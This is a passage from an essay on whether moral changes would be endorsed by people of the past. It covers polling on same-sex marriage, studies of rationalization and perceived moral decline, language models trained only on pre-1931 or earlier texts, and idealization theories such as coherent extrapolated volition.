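Rosenfeld reports in *Moving a Mountain* that in 1988, 11.6 percent of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and in 2016, 59.2 percent did. He compared this change with changes in every attitude covered by two major American surveys, using answers going back to 1952, and found few that were as large. Earlier work had found that average opinion on most subjects hardly changes. So someone who picks votes for women, interracial marriage and same-sex marriage as examples of moral change is picking extreme cases.

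In 2011, and again in 2012 with General Social Survey data up to 2010, the sociologist Dawn Baunach found that the rise in support for same-sex marriage came more from people changing their minds than from younger generations replacing older ones. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used answers from 13,483 adults in 1988 and between 2004 and 2018, likewise found that the rise came mainly from people of all ages becoming more supportive at the same time.

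Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, went back further by using an older question, on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. In 1973, 11.8 percent of Americans answered "not wrong at all", and in 2018, 58.3 percent did. With 39,772 answers, they estimated how approval varied with a person's year of birth and with the year of the survey. Multiplying the effect of survey year by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying the effect of birth year by the rise in the average birth year gives the change from replacement. Over the whole period, change within cohorts accounted for about 58 percent of the rise and replacement for 37 percent, and the straight-line estimate leaves the small remainder unexplained. The balance shifted a great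 deal over time:

| Period | Change within cohorts | Change from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

The first row is the most surprising. Overall opinion barely changed until 1991 because accepting young people were replacing disapproving old ones while the people in between became less accepting. Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute this decline to ageing. It could also have been a reaction to AIDS, which arrived in the 1980s, and the method can't separate the two, because everyone who lives through a decade also gets ten years older. In 1991, people who had lived with more visible gay neighbours did not seem to be coming to endorse them, but twenty-five years later they were.

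Even then, most of the oldest opponents of same-sex marriage did not change their minds. Among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, support rose from 17 percent in 2003 to 31 percent in 2013, according to Pew figures in The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*. Support among those born after 1980 rose from 51 to 70 percent. In the 2013 poll, Pew asked people who had changed their minds why. About a third said they knew someone who was gay, and a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. These are people's own accounts of a change that may have happened years before. Lee and Mutz (2018), who interviewed the same people three times to study such changes, write that scholars know a great deal about who supports same-sex marriage but have little evidence about what changed people's views.

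People can also turn against a moral change they once accepted. Republican support for same-sex marriage peaked at 55 percent in 2021 and 2022, then fell to 41 percent by May 2025. Some of that fall may come from supporters leaving the party and opponents joining it, but it happened too fast for generational replacement to explain. Republicans who supported same-sex marriage in 2021 had lived with it nationwide for six years.

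### What approval after the fact is worth

People who opposed a change as adults and later came to support it give better evidence of its merits than people whose judgment the change helped to form. But they may have changed their minds because the change turned out well, or only because it happened.

The psychologist Kristin Laurin found evidence that people approve of a change partly because it has happened. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of events that people knew were coming. San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles on city property, Ontario banned smoking in certain outdoor places, and Donald Trump became president in January 2017. Laurin compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after each event. In all three cases, people rationalized the new situation more once it had begun, playing up its good side and playing down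 its bad side. They had learned almost nothing new about water bottles in those few days. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin describes people as "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better".

Someone who trusts hindsight can reply that rationalization of this kind is quick, whereas approval of interracial marriage grew very slowly. In 1958, about half of the American states already allowed such marriages, and some, such as New York, had never banned them. If living under an arrangement were enough to win people over, national approval could hardly have been as low as 4 percent that year. Support for same-sex marriage had been rising for more than twenty years when the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015, so most of the rise cannot have been people rationalizing the ruling.

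Court rulings don't have a uniform effect on attitudes either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the same-sex marriage ruling moved attitudes less. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite a 2018 study which found that anti-gay feeling increased after federal legalisation among some residents of states that had not passed a same-sex marriage law of their own. People also sometimes reject a moral reform after living under it for years. Americans banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban thirteen years later.

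A more ambitious reply is that rationalizing can teach people something. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2019) describes how people act, make up beliefs and desires that would have justified the act, and then adopt them. He argues that this can be useful because much behaviour comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which may contain good sense that nobody has put into words. A man who was polite to his son's husband only because his wife insisted, and who then explained to himself why that was right, might hit on a true reason. But people can find reasons for any custom this way. Planters' sons who grew up giving orders to enslaved people also found reasons for it, and some wrote them down at length.

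A better test is to introduce a change, withdraw it, and then ask people whether they want it back. Stockholm did this with a charge for driving into the city. Polls before the trial found that most residents opposed it. The city charged drivers from January to July 2006, then stopped and held a referendum in September. A narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back. They could not have been rationalizing the status quo, because there was no charge when they voted. Most of the surrounding municipalities that held their own votes rejected it. New York, by contrast, began its own charge in January 2025 and kept it in place. Polls over the following months found rising support in the city, but that could have come from faster traffic, Laurin's effect, or both.

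Hardly any moral change allows a trial like Stockholm's. No government could have legalised interracial marriage for seven months, dissolved the marriages and then asked the public what it thought. The nearest equivalent is when one place changes before others. Massachusetts allowed same-sex marriage in 2004, and its neighbours could watch for several years before deciding. The neighbours' later approval counts for more than that of people who had no choice, because they had seen the result before they had a reason to reconcile themselves to it.

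### How people expect morals to change

These polls all ask people about the present. Psychologists have also asked people what they expect public opinion to be in the future, and the answers help explain why so many find it easy to believe that future generations will endorse them.

*The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) reports six studies showing that people, whichever side they are on, tend to expect others to come to share their views. This expectation appeared in several cultures and was stronger than the tendency to overestimate how many people already agree. It was strongest when people thought their view was objectively correct rather than a matter of taste, so it ought to be especially strong for moral convictions. In one experiment it affected people's bets on how popular politicians would become, and in a field experiment with 660,542 people it affected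 political donations. In the Harvard Kennedy School's *Paralysis through optimism*, Rogers suggests that people who are sure opinion will move their way may do less to bring that about.

Opposing sides can't both be right that future generations will agree with them. In 2009, just after Barack Obama took office, the Democratic strategist James Carville published *40 More Years: How the Democrats Will Rule the Next Generation*. The Democrats lost the House of Representatives the following year. Presumably many Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 also expected their grandchildren to agree with them, though no pollster seems to have asked. If people generally underestimate how far their descendants' values will differ from theirs, they will be too relaxed about leaving moral questions to later generations. They will also be more shocked than they expected when they learn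 in detail what a future generation might believe, which fits Hanson's description of his audiences.

The same bias may affect how people picture the visitor from the past. Someone confident that the priest from Burgundy would accept a woman judge once she had explained herself may be assuming that anyone who thinks for long enough ends up agreeing with them. This is only a suspicion, because Rogers and colleagues studied expectations about the future, not guesses about people of the past, but the two are similar enough to make it reasonable.

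Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) assembled surveys and new experiments with about 12.5 million responses in total. They found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed it for as long as pollsters have asked, which is at least 70 years. People attribute the decline both to individuals getting worse as they age and to each new generation being worse than the last. In 2020, American participants said that people were less kind, honest and nice than in 2005.

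Yet when pollsters have asked people to rate the behaviour of those around them at the time, the ratings have not fallen. Mastroianni and Gilbert examined some two hundred American surveys spanning seven decades, according to Columbia Magazine's *Is America in Moral Decline?* If kindness had been declining throughout, people in 2020 should have rated their contemporaries lower than people in the 1950s rated theirs. The two psychologists therefore call the perceived decline an illusion. They argue that people pay more attention to bad news about others than to good, which makes the present look bad, and that the sting of bad memories fades faster than the pleasure of good ones, which makes the past look better than it was.

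If this explanation is right, the illusion should weaken or disappear when people judge those they know well, since they don't learn about their friends from the news. The same participants in 2020 did say that the people they knew personally had improved. The illusion should also weaken for times before people were born, because they have no fond memories of those times. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* repeated one of the experiments on whether people think morality has declined, and gave it full marks for replicability.

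The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, agrees that people have complained of decline since good polls began in 1949 and probably for much longer, but doubts part of the argument. Steady ratings don't prove steady behaviour, because if standards shift along with conduct, people in every decade will rate their neighbours as fairly decent while meaning something different by it. Southey's ghost would have given an honest, kindly atheist a poor mark, while most people in London today would not think to mark him down for his atheism. The surveys are good evidence that Americans have not become ruder by their own standards, but they can't show whether a person from 1800 would find them wicked.

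People who live through large moral change can come to accept each change and still feel that society as a whole has got worse, so approval in single-issue polls doesn't amount to endorsement of the present. In 2015, the year same-sex marriage became legal throughout the United States, three quarters of Americans told pollsters that addressing the country's "moral breakdown" should be a high priority for the government. Many of them must have approved of interracial marriage, and a good number of same-sex marriage too.

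The priest would be even more prone to this than they are. He would know the present mostly through strangers and the news, with no old friends to correct his impression, and he would compare it with a village whose quarrels he had already begun to forget.

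## Language models trained only on old texts

Pollsters began asking about moral questions in the 1930s, when nobody who had been an adult in 1800 was still alive. Several research teams have recently tried to get around this with *vintage language models*. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue any passage and, with further training, answer questions. A vintage language model learns only from texts written before a chosen cutoff date.

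A language model trained only on old texts seems to let anyone question a visitor from the past. Its answers may surprise the people who built it, whereas Southey's ghost could give only the opinions Southey wrote for him. Researchers can ask the model questions nobody asked at the time, and repeat each one a hundred times. Unlike a migrant or an elderly poll respondent, it has not spent years getting used to the present.

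It would be cheaper to tell an ordinary chatbot to answer as if it were 1800. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed. No instruction fully removes what the model has learned about later events, so it would not be reacting to the present for the first time.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well modern models imitate the writing of an earlier period. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. A program they had trained to date texts most often placed its continuations in the 21st century, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. After further training on about 2,000 passages from the period, a smaller model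 produced text that the program misclassified as period writing.

Human experts were harder to fool. They saw four answers to each question: one from a real book, one from a model with further training on the period, and two from ordinary models. They picked the real passage 56 percent of the time and the specially trained model's answer 30 percent. But when experts judged answers one at a time, they agreed only moderately. One difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric an answer must be to sound plausible for 1914. Anyone who invents opinions for the nobleman or the priest faces the same difficulty, usually without a real passage for comparison.

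Modern models also tend to understate moral change. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, had four current models estimate how people in 40 countries answered the World Values Survey between about 1999 and 2023. Their estimates for each country were generally several years out of date. They captured only part of the change and rarely showed a country reversing direction. Models would probably do worse at estimating change over two hundred years, which is less well documented.

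### How talkie works, and what it predicts

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) believed talkie was the largest vintage model when they released it in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

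All of this text came from paper. Conventional scanning software garbles old print so badly that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on its output performed only 30 percent as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes, but the team found that they tend to insert modern facts into old books.

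At this stage a model can only continue a passage. To teach talkie to converse, the team first trained it on questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, then graded how well talkie's answers followed instructions, and the team trained talkie towards the answers with higher grades. Lastly, the team trained talkie on its conversations with another Claude model.

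The makers admit that a modern judge inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this stage, one smaller version answered in the style of listicles. An odd style is easy to notice, but if the judge also slightly favoured milder opinions, that would be much harder to notice and would matter more to anyone who wanted talkie's opinion of the present.

Some later text got into the training data too. Old books reappear in modern editions with new introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. The team filtered the collection for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The released version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

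The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports talkie's predictions for 2026. Europe would have a billion inhabitants and a network of iron railways, people would spend the winter in Paris and the summer in London, and steamships would travel from London to New York in ten days. The steamship prediction was out of date even before the model's training cutoff, since the fastest liners of the 1920s already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. When asked about a second world war, talkie predicted that none would come because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but it mentioned possible quarrels between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Some facts about the war had leaked into its training data, but apparently they didn't affect this answer.

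The historian Benjamin Breen, who tried talkie before its release, has an explanation for the slow steamships. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he reports asking 100 copies of it what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Asked about the American president, talkie once named James Buchanan and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. Breen therefore describes it as a free-floating index of ideas from the 19th and early 20th centuries. When he asked it for poems, the results came from an earlier or later period depending on how old-fashioned his wording was. Its reply to a description of today's world might likewise be in the manner of 1850 or 1925, depending on the wording.

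The makers' most systematic test of how talkie handles the future measures surprise. A language model gives every text a probability, and the surprise of a text is

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes,

where a byte is roughly one letter. If a model gives a sentence of 100 bytes a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, for example, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the scores by decade. Surprise rises after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

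These scores measure how unlikely the wording was, not how shocking the later 20th century would have seemed in 1930. A vaccine with a new name could score high even though people would have welcomed it, and a massacre could score low because newspapers had already described so many.

### Models with earlier cutoffs

By 1930 people knew about aeroplanes and radio, and women could vote in Britain and the United States. Even if talkie were a perfect record of its period, it would reflect people who already took for granted much of what a visitor from 1800 would find strange. Models with earlier cutoffs exist, but they contain much less knowledge.

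Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The model has 7.24 billion parameters, and almost 98 percent of its training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. To keep modern influence out of its conversation, the team trained it on answers that used only words from a particular period source, plus a few common words such as "the".

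Some later facts still got in. The team traced two of them, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and collections that the library catalogue dates by the year the series began. They add that later social values may also have got in and would be difficult to detect. This is a more serious problem for a test of what the past would have endorsed, because a slightly more tolerant attitude to divorce would not stand out in a model with a 1913 cutoff the way a fact about 1964 does.

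Luo and colleagues also tested how much vintage models know about their own past. They asked each model about the same 1,744 events and counted how many of those before its cutoff it could describe correctly and date to the right year:

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events it described and dated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5 percent |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2 percent |
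| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6 percent |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2 percent |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0 percent |

Size probably explains much of this, but the models with earlier cutoffs are small partly because less text is available to train them. If a model can produce almost no accurate statements about the period before 1875, its evaluations of later events are of very little use.

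Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich helped build Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training texts end at dates from 1913 to 1946. Luo and colleagues say the models were trained on 80 billion tokens. The Zurich team claims that its models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their period more reliably than modern models instructed to do so, but *History LLMs* gives no test results for this. If the 1913 model condemned a practice that the 1946 model accepted, a researcher could see roughly when views in the written record changed.

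Of these models, *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to 1800. It has 983 million parameters, and Liu trained it on 12,262 books in classical Chinese. Few of the digital copies carry dates, so Liu first assigned each book to whichever dynasty its opening lines mentioned. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the 6th century. That collection had little from after 1644 except stray material that was much too late. When Liu gave the first model, trained on that collection, a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, it continued with the next.

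For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 re-date most of the books, then deleted passages that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. An audit still found at least four whole books from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu then measured the model's surprise on chronicles that historians compiled after the cutoff. Relative to a modern model's, its surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The rise began before 1840, so Liu thinks the model's coverage really ends nearer 1820.

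Lüshi-1840's training texts stop around 1820, which is almost the right date for the thought experiment, but the model only continues passages and can't hold a conversation. The texts are books from a small educated class, along with Buddhist and Daoist scriptures. At best, the model could suggest how a Chinese scholar of 1820 might have written about the present, and his complaints would have differed from those of a Burgundian priest.

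### Twelve moral questions for a model of 1930

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, put moral questions to talkie, a model whose training text ends at 1930, and studied how its answers affected living people. They wanted to know whether contact with the model would weaken the illusion of moral decline that Mastroianni and Gilbert described.

The twelve questions came from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey. They covered paid work for married women, women in high office, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, interracial marriage, openly gay teachers, the death penalty, hitting children who misbehave, euthanasia and police permits for guns.

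The team rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence with no moral words, and the model had to supply a verdict and a reason. For instance, a 1936 question about "the birth control movement" became a sentence about married couples using means to limit the number of their children. Some wordings took several attempts. Talkie completed "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it meant giving birth, so the team changed it to "deliberately end a pregnancy".

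The team sampled 25 answers from each model to each sentence and chose one, unedited, as representative, preferring the side the model took most often. Talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called the death penalty for murder justifiable because such a dreadful crime could not be punished too severely. Its answers on euthanasia and on hitting children were split between the two sides. The team also put the sentences to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, which took the opposite side from talkie on ten of the twelve. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in almost a third of an initial batch of answers, so the team made it choose.

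The participants were 240 adults in the United States and Britain. On a seven-point scale, each rated how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much they did 20 and 100 years ago. The team then randomly assigned 121 of them to talkie, under the name "1930-AI", and 119 to GPT-5.5, and told them what kind of text their model was trained on.

After a short conversation with the model, each participant saw four of the twelve sentences and tried to predict the model's verdict and reason. They had three tries at each sentence, and another AI model scored every try from 0 to 5. They could then ask the model whatever they liked before giving the ratings again. The median session lasted 22 minutes.

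The team measured perceived decline by subtracting the rating of people 100 years ago from the rating of people today, so a negative number means people seem to have got worse.

| Measure | talkie, before | talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating today minus rating 100 years ago | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
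| Share who said people value goodness less today than 100 years ago | 61.2 percent | 40.5 percent | 53.8 percent | 50.4 percent |

The average illusion disappeared in the talkie group. The change there was 0.79 points larger than in the GPT-5.5 group (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Almost all of the talkie group's change came from a lower opinion of the past, and ratings of people today barely moved. Ratings of how well people live up to their values shifted in the same direction, but somewhat less.

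People in the talkie group were also more likely to say that the conversation had changed how they saw past and present, but no more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values. One participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking", which is close to the idea behind the repugnance argument.

The experiment shows how people of 2026 judge 1930, which is the reverse of the visitor's task. It also doesn't show why the ratings fell. Participants rated kindness and honesty just after reading verdicts on race, sex and punishment, the subjects on which standards have changed most. Scott Alexander's objection to the original surveys therefore applies here too, because participants may have marked the past down by present standards.

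The choice of questions made this more likely. The team first ranked candidate General Social Survey questions by how far public opinion had moved. Participants in the talkie group used their free conversation mostly to ask about women, race and homosexuality, and Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to these topics may have caused part of the effect. These participants also knew that their model was historical, while the other group had no reason to think about the past. The team suggests a closer comparison with the twin that talkie's makers built, which has the same design but was trained on modern web text.

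It is also unclear how well talkie's verdicts match public opinion in 1930, because Gallup's polls began in 1935. The team compared talkie's answers to the eight Gallup questions with the oldest poll results available, some from the 1960s. Talkie and the public were on the same side on five of the eight, or five of seven without abortion, where the poll had asked about a particular case. Coin flips would match at least five of the eight more than a third of the time, so the matches are hardly evidence that talkie is right. The mismatches don't prove it wrong, because opinion may have changed between 1930 and the polls. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed.

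### How well models imitate the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 866 questions, with correct answers taken from 187 English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Most of the questions specify who is speaking. One asks how central Macaulay was to the start of Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, gave in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves, long before Macaulay's memorandum, whereas a British commission in 1882 had credited Macaulay. A model that answered for both in one general "voice of the period" would get at least one of them wrong.

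Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways and got sharply different results. When they compared the probability each model assigned to the real answer with the probabilities it assigned to false ones, the basic version of talkie, which had no training in conversation, did best. But it was right only about 40 percent of the time on fill-in-the-gap questions and 25 percent on passages in a specified voice. Modern models did far better when the models had to write their own answers. On the questions about voice, real passages from the period average 90 points, while GPT-5.6 scored about 72 and the conversational version of talkie scored 33.

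These scores also show how much modern models have improved since GPT-4o, which scored 26 points. If someone asks GPT-6 for a passage from 1884, a program that dates texts usually places the result within four years of that date. But the passages exaggerate the features of the period. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where they wouldn't have, and women are too pious. A modern model playing the priest would therefore probably overstate how shocked people of the past would have been by the present.

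Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from modern models that reflect more on what they write, rather than from models trained only on old texts. Such chatbots may be good enough for a history lesson, but immediate endorsement is harder to simulate. A model trained on later texts imitates a first reaction to the present, and the imitation depends on what recent writers think a person of the past would have said.

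### Texts and minds

In 2024 the psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues proposed using vintage models as stand-ins for populations that researchers can no longer study. They hoped, as quoted by Underwood and colleagues, that the models would reproduce the "collective mentality of the historical people whose writings were used to build them". *Chronologic* replies, citing the linguist Thierry Poibeau, that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. Breen likewise thinks that a model has no special access to the inner lives of the authors in its training data, so asking a simulated Lincoln about his private depression will produce historical fiction.

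What people wrote differs most from what they thought on subjects they had reason to keep quiet about, as Bentham did about sex between men. People also write differently for print than they talk at home, so a sermon against luxury is weak evidence of whether the preacher would have turned down central heating.

Most people of the past also left no writing. When Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, most described a man with a profession such as physician or journalist, often living in London. Göttlich and colleagues cite Ahmad's warning that the models inherit inequalities in which archives survived, which ones libraries digitised and which languages dominate. Most of these models were trained almost entirely on English text, so they have no direct access to the Burgundian priest, let alone to a woman cutting cane in Saint-Domingue.

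This limitation nearly rules out using these models to support claims about what most people in 1800 would have thought. It matters less for the idealization argument, because the people who could have blocked good changes wrote a great deal. A good model of what they published would provide some evidence about them, though it would miss whatever they kept out of print.

To recover other voices, Breen suggests building a thousand characters, including peasants, labourers and priests, from the parish, court and tax records of late 18th-century France, and having them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. The records would show what a peasant owned and whom he married, but seldom what he thought of the king. For his opinions, the model would have to rely on other texts, many of them by people who had never been peasants.

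### What a sound test would need

No published study seems to have described today's world to a vintage model and recorded its evaluation. Yakura and colleagues list presenting such a model with present-day ideas among the possible uses of their method, but their experiment measured the participants, not the model's responses. Luo and colleagues leave the question of how vintage models respond to "future" events for later research.

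The first problem would be writing the description of the present. It would have to be short, since talkie loses track of long conversations, and it could use only words that already had their present meaning in the model's training texts. In 1913, for example, a "computer" was a person who did sums. Researchers would need several versions, some by people who admire the present and others by people who don't, because a model may simply follow the description's tone. They would also have to report how the answers varied over many runs, since a single answer from talkie might reflect its texts from the 1850s or those from the 1920s.

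The model should pass a test with known answers before anyone trusts its verdict on 2026. Researchers could describe the changes of the 1920s and 1930s to a model whose training texts end in 1913, then compare its reactions with letters, newspapers and the earliest polls. One such change is women gaining the vote in the United States in 1920, since Americans left plenty of evidence about who welcomed it. If the model could not predict how people reacted to changes a few years after its cutoff, its predictions about changes a century later would not be reliable.

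The same method could help supply the fair collection of good and bad changes that the repugnance argument still lacks. Researchers could ask a model about hundreds of changes in an afternoon, including disasters such as the German sterilisation law of 1933 and reforms that few people now regret. People today would still have to decide which changes were good, but the list would not consist only of good changes that once looked repugnant.

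Yakura and colleagues also suggest building a "century ladder" of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000. In addition, they suggest training a 1930 model further on different records of the next twenty years, one without the Second World War. These models could give a rough picture of later endorsement by showing how long after a change objections to it disappear from print, and whether they would have disappeared without a particular event.

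A model that could stand in for a person of 1800 will be much harder to build than one for 1930. Talkie's makers estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931. Far less text survives from before 1800, and Breen found that talkie has trouble imitating anything much earlier than the 18th century.

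## Whether better-informed people of the past would have approved

A perfect language model of 1800 could show only what people thought in 1800, with the information and blind spots they had. To estimate what they would have endorsed with better information and fewer blind spots, writers usually use hypothetical cases.

In one such case, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and have to tell it what to do. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, Greeks who gave it their own values directly would have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. If they instead suspect they are wrong about some things and want an instruction their descendants won't regret, the obvious candidates all fail. The AI can't follow an order to do "what is right" unless someone spells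 out what it should compute. An order to do whatever people will approve of in a thousand years fails because the AI would shape those people, and without it they might have damaged their own brains in the pursuit of bliss. The Greeks could order it to move towards liberal democracy only if they already knew that this was the right direction.

Anyone asking whether better-informed people of the past would have approved needs a way to describe a good change of mind without mentioning the views people end up with. Arbital gives the examples of people learning new facts, considering more arguments and coming to understand themselves better.

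### Coherent extrapolated volition

This approach comes from Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all living people. The AI would do what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so agreement doesn't mean a simple majority.

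The phrase about the people we wish we were covers cases where the problem isn't a lack of information. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, Fred would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people acting on someone else's behalf should rely only on short-distance extrapolations, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling for someone's own good. If Fred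 has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. The priest's approval of present-day Dijon would be a medium-distance extrapolation at best, so by Yudkowsky's standard a politician should not claim it on the priest's behalf.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Arbital's Greeks might similarly be horrified to find no glorious deaths in what their extrapolated selves want, and overrule the result.

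### What the Greeks might have concluded

There is a fairly good chance that better-informed ancient Greeks would have rejected slavery. Aristotle defended it partly with a factual claim, that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the ability to deliberate. He also wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, so learning about the power loom would have weakened his defense further. Some Greeks already rejected the idea of natural slavery, including the orator Alcidamas, who said in the 4th century BC that nature has made nobody a slave. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also includes everyone alive, even people without power, so an Athenian version would extrapolate the wishes of tens of thousands of enslaved people along with those of their owners.

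The prospects of approval are worse among people who valued glory in battle. Homer comes close to describing a better-informed person in the *Odyssey*, when Odysseus meets the ghost of Achilles, who chose a short and famous life over a long and obscure one. Achilles now knows what death is like, and he says that he would rather work for a poor farmer than rule over all the dead. But he then asks about his son, and walks off delighted when he hears how well the young man fought. Knowing more changed his opinion of his own early death but not his admiration for war.

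*Value evolution*, the essay that denies there can be evidence of moral progress, makes a similar claim in general terms. It puts the virtues of the *Iliad* close to *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together so well that further thought wouldn't change them. It says Christianity then made the conflicts within people's values far worse by asking warriors to love their enemies. If so, a Greek of Homer's time who thought hard about his values might have ended up near where he started. One reader objected that CEV settles the conflicts among the values people already have, as they would want, and doesn't forecast what they will come to value. On that reading, the actual route from Homer to modern Greece doesn't show where the extrapolated Greeks would end up, or that they would agree with anyone alive today.

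### Railton's adviser and Lewis's ideal conditions

Philosophers had been applying the same idea to individuals. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring it through his test that the better of two options is the one people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both.

The American philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink water instead. For Railton, the informed self is an adviser, and what counts is what he wants for the actual person, not what he wants for himself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states the view like this:

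x is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want x.

Shemmer argues that an adviser couldn't reasonably want someone to have a desire that they had no rational way of acquiring, so he can recommend only what he could reliably convey to them. An adviser to the Burgundian priest would have to convey his advice to a man who might mistake it for a temptation of the devil.

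David Lewis, in a 1989 paper on dispositional theories of value, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant wanting to want it, which is why an addict can crave a drug without valuing it. His ideal conditions were the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which required being able to imagine it accurately. Sobel notes that Lewis did not also require people to know every truth.

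Railton's adviser shows what is good for the person he advises, which may be terrible for others. A planter who learned everything about slavery might correctly conclude that it suited him. Railton treated morality separately, in terms of what people would approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. But a planter who counted the interests of the people he enslaves equally with his own would already have given up most of his defence of slavery. The idealization argument therefore depends heavily on whether learning more would lead him to equal concern, or whether that concern has to be added separately.

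### Four ways to idealize a slaveholder

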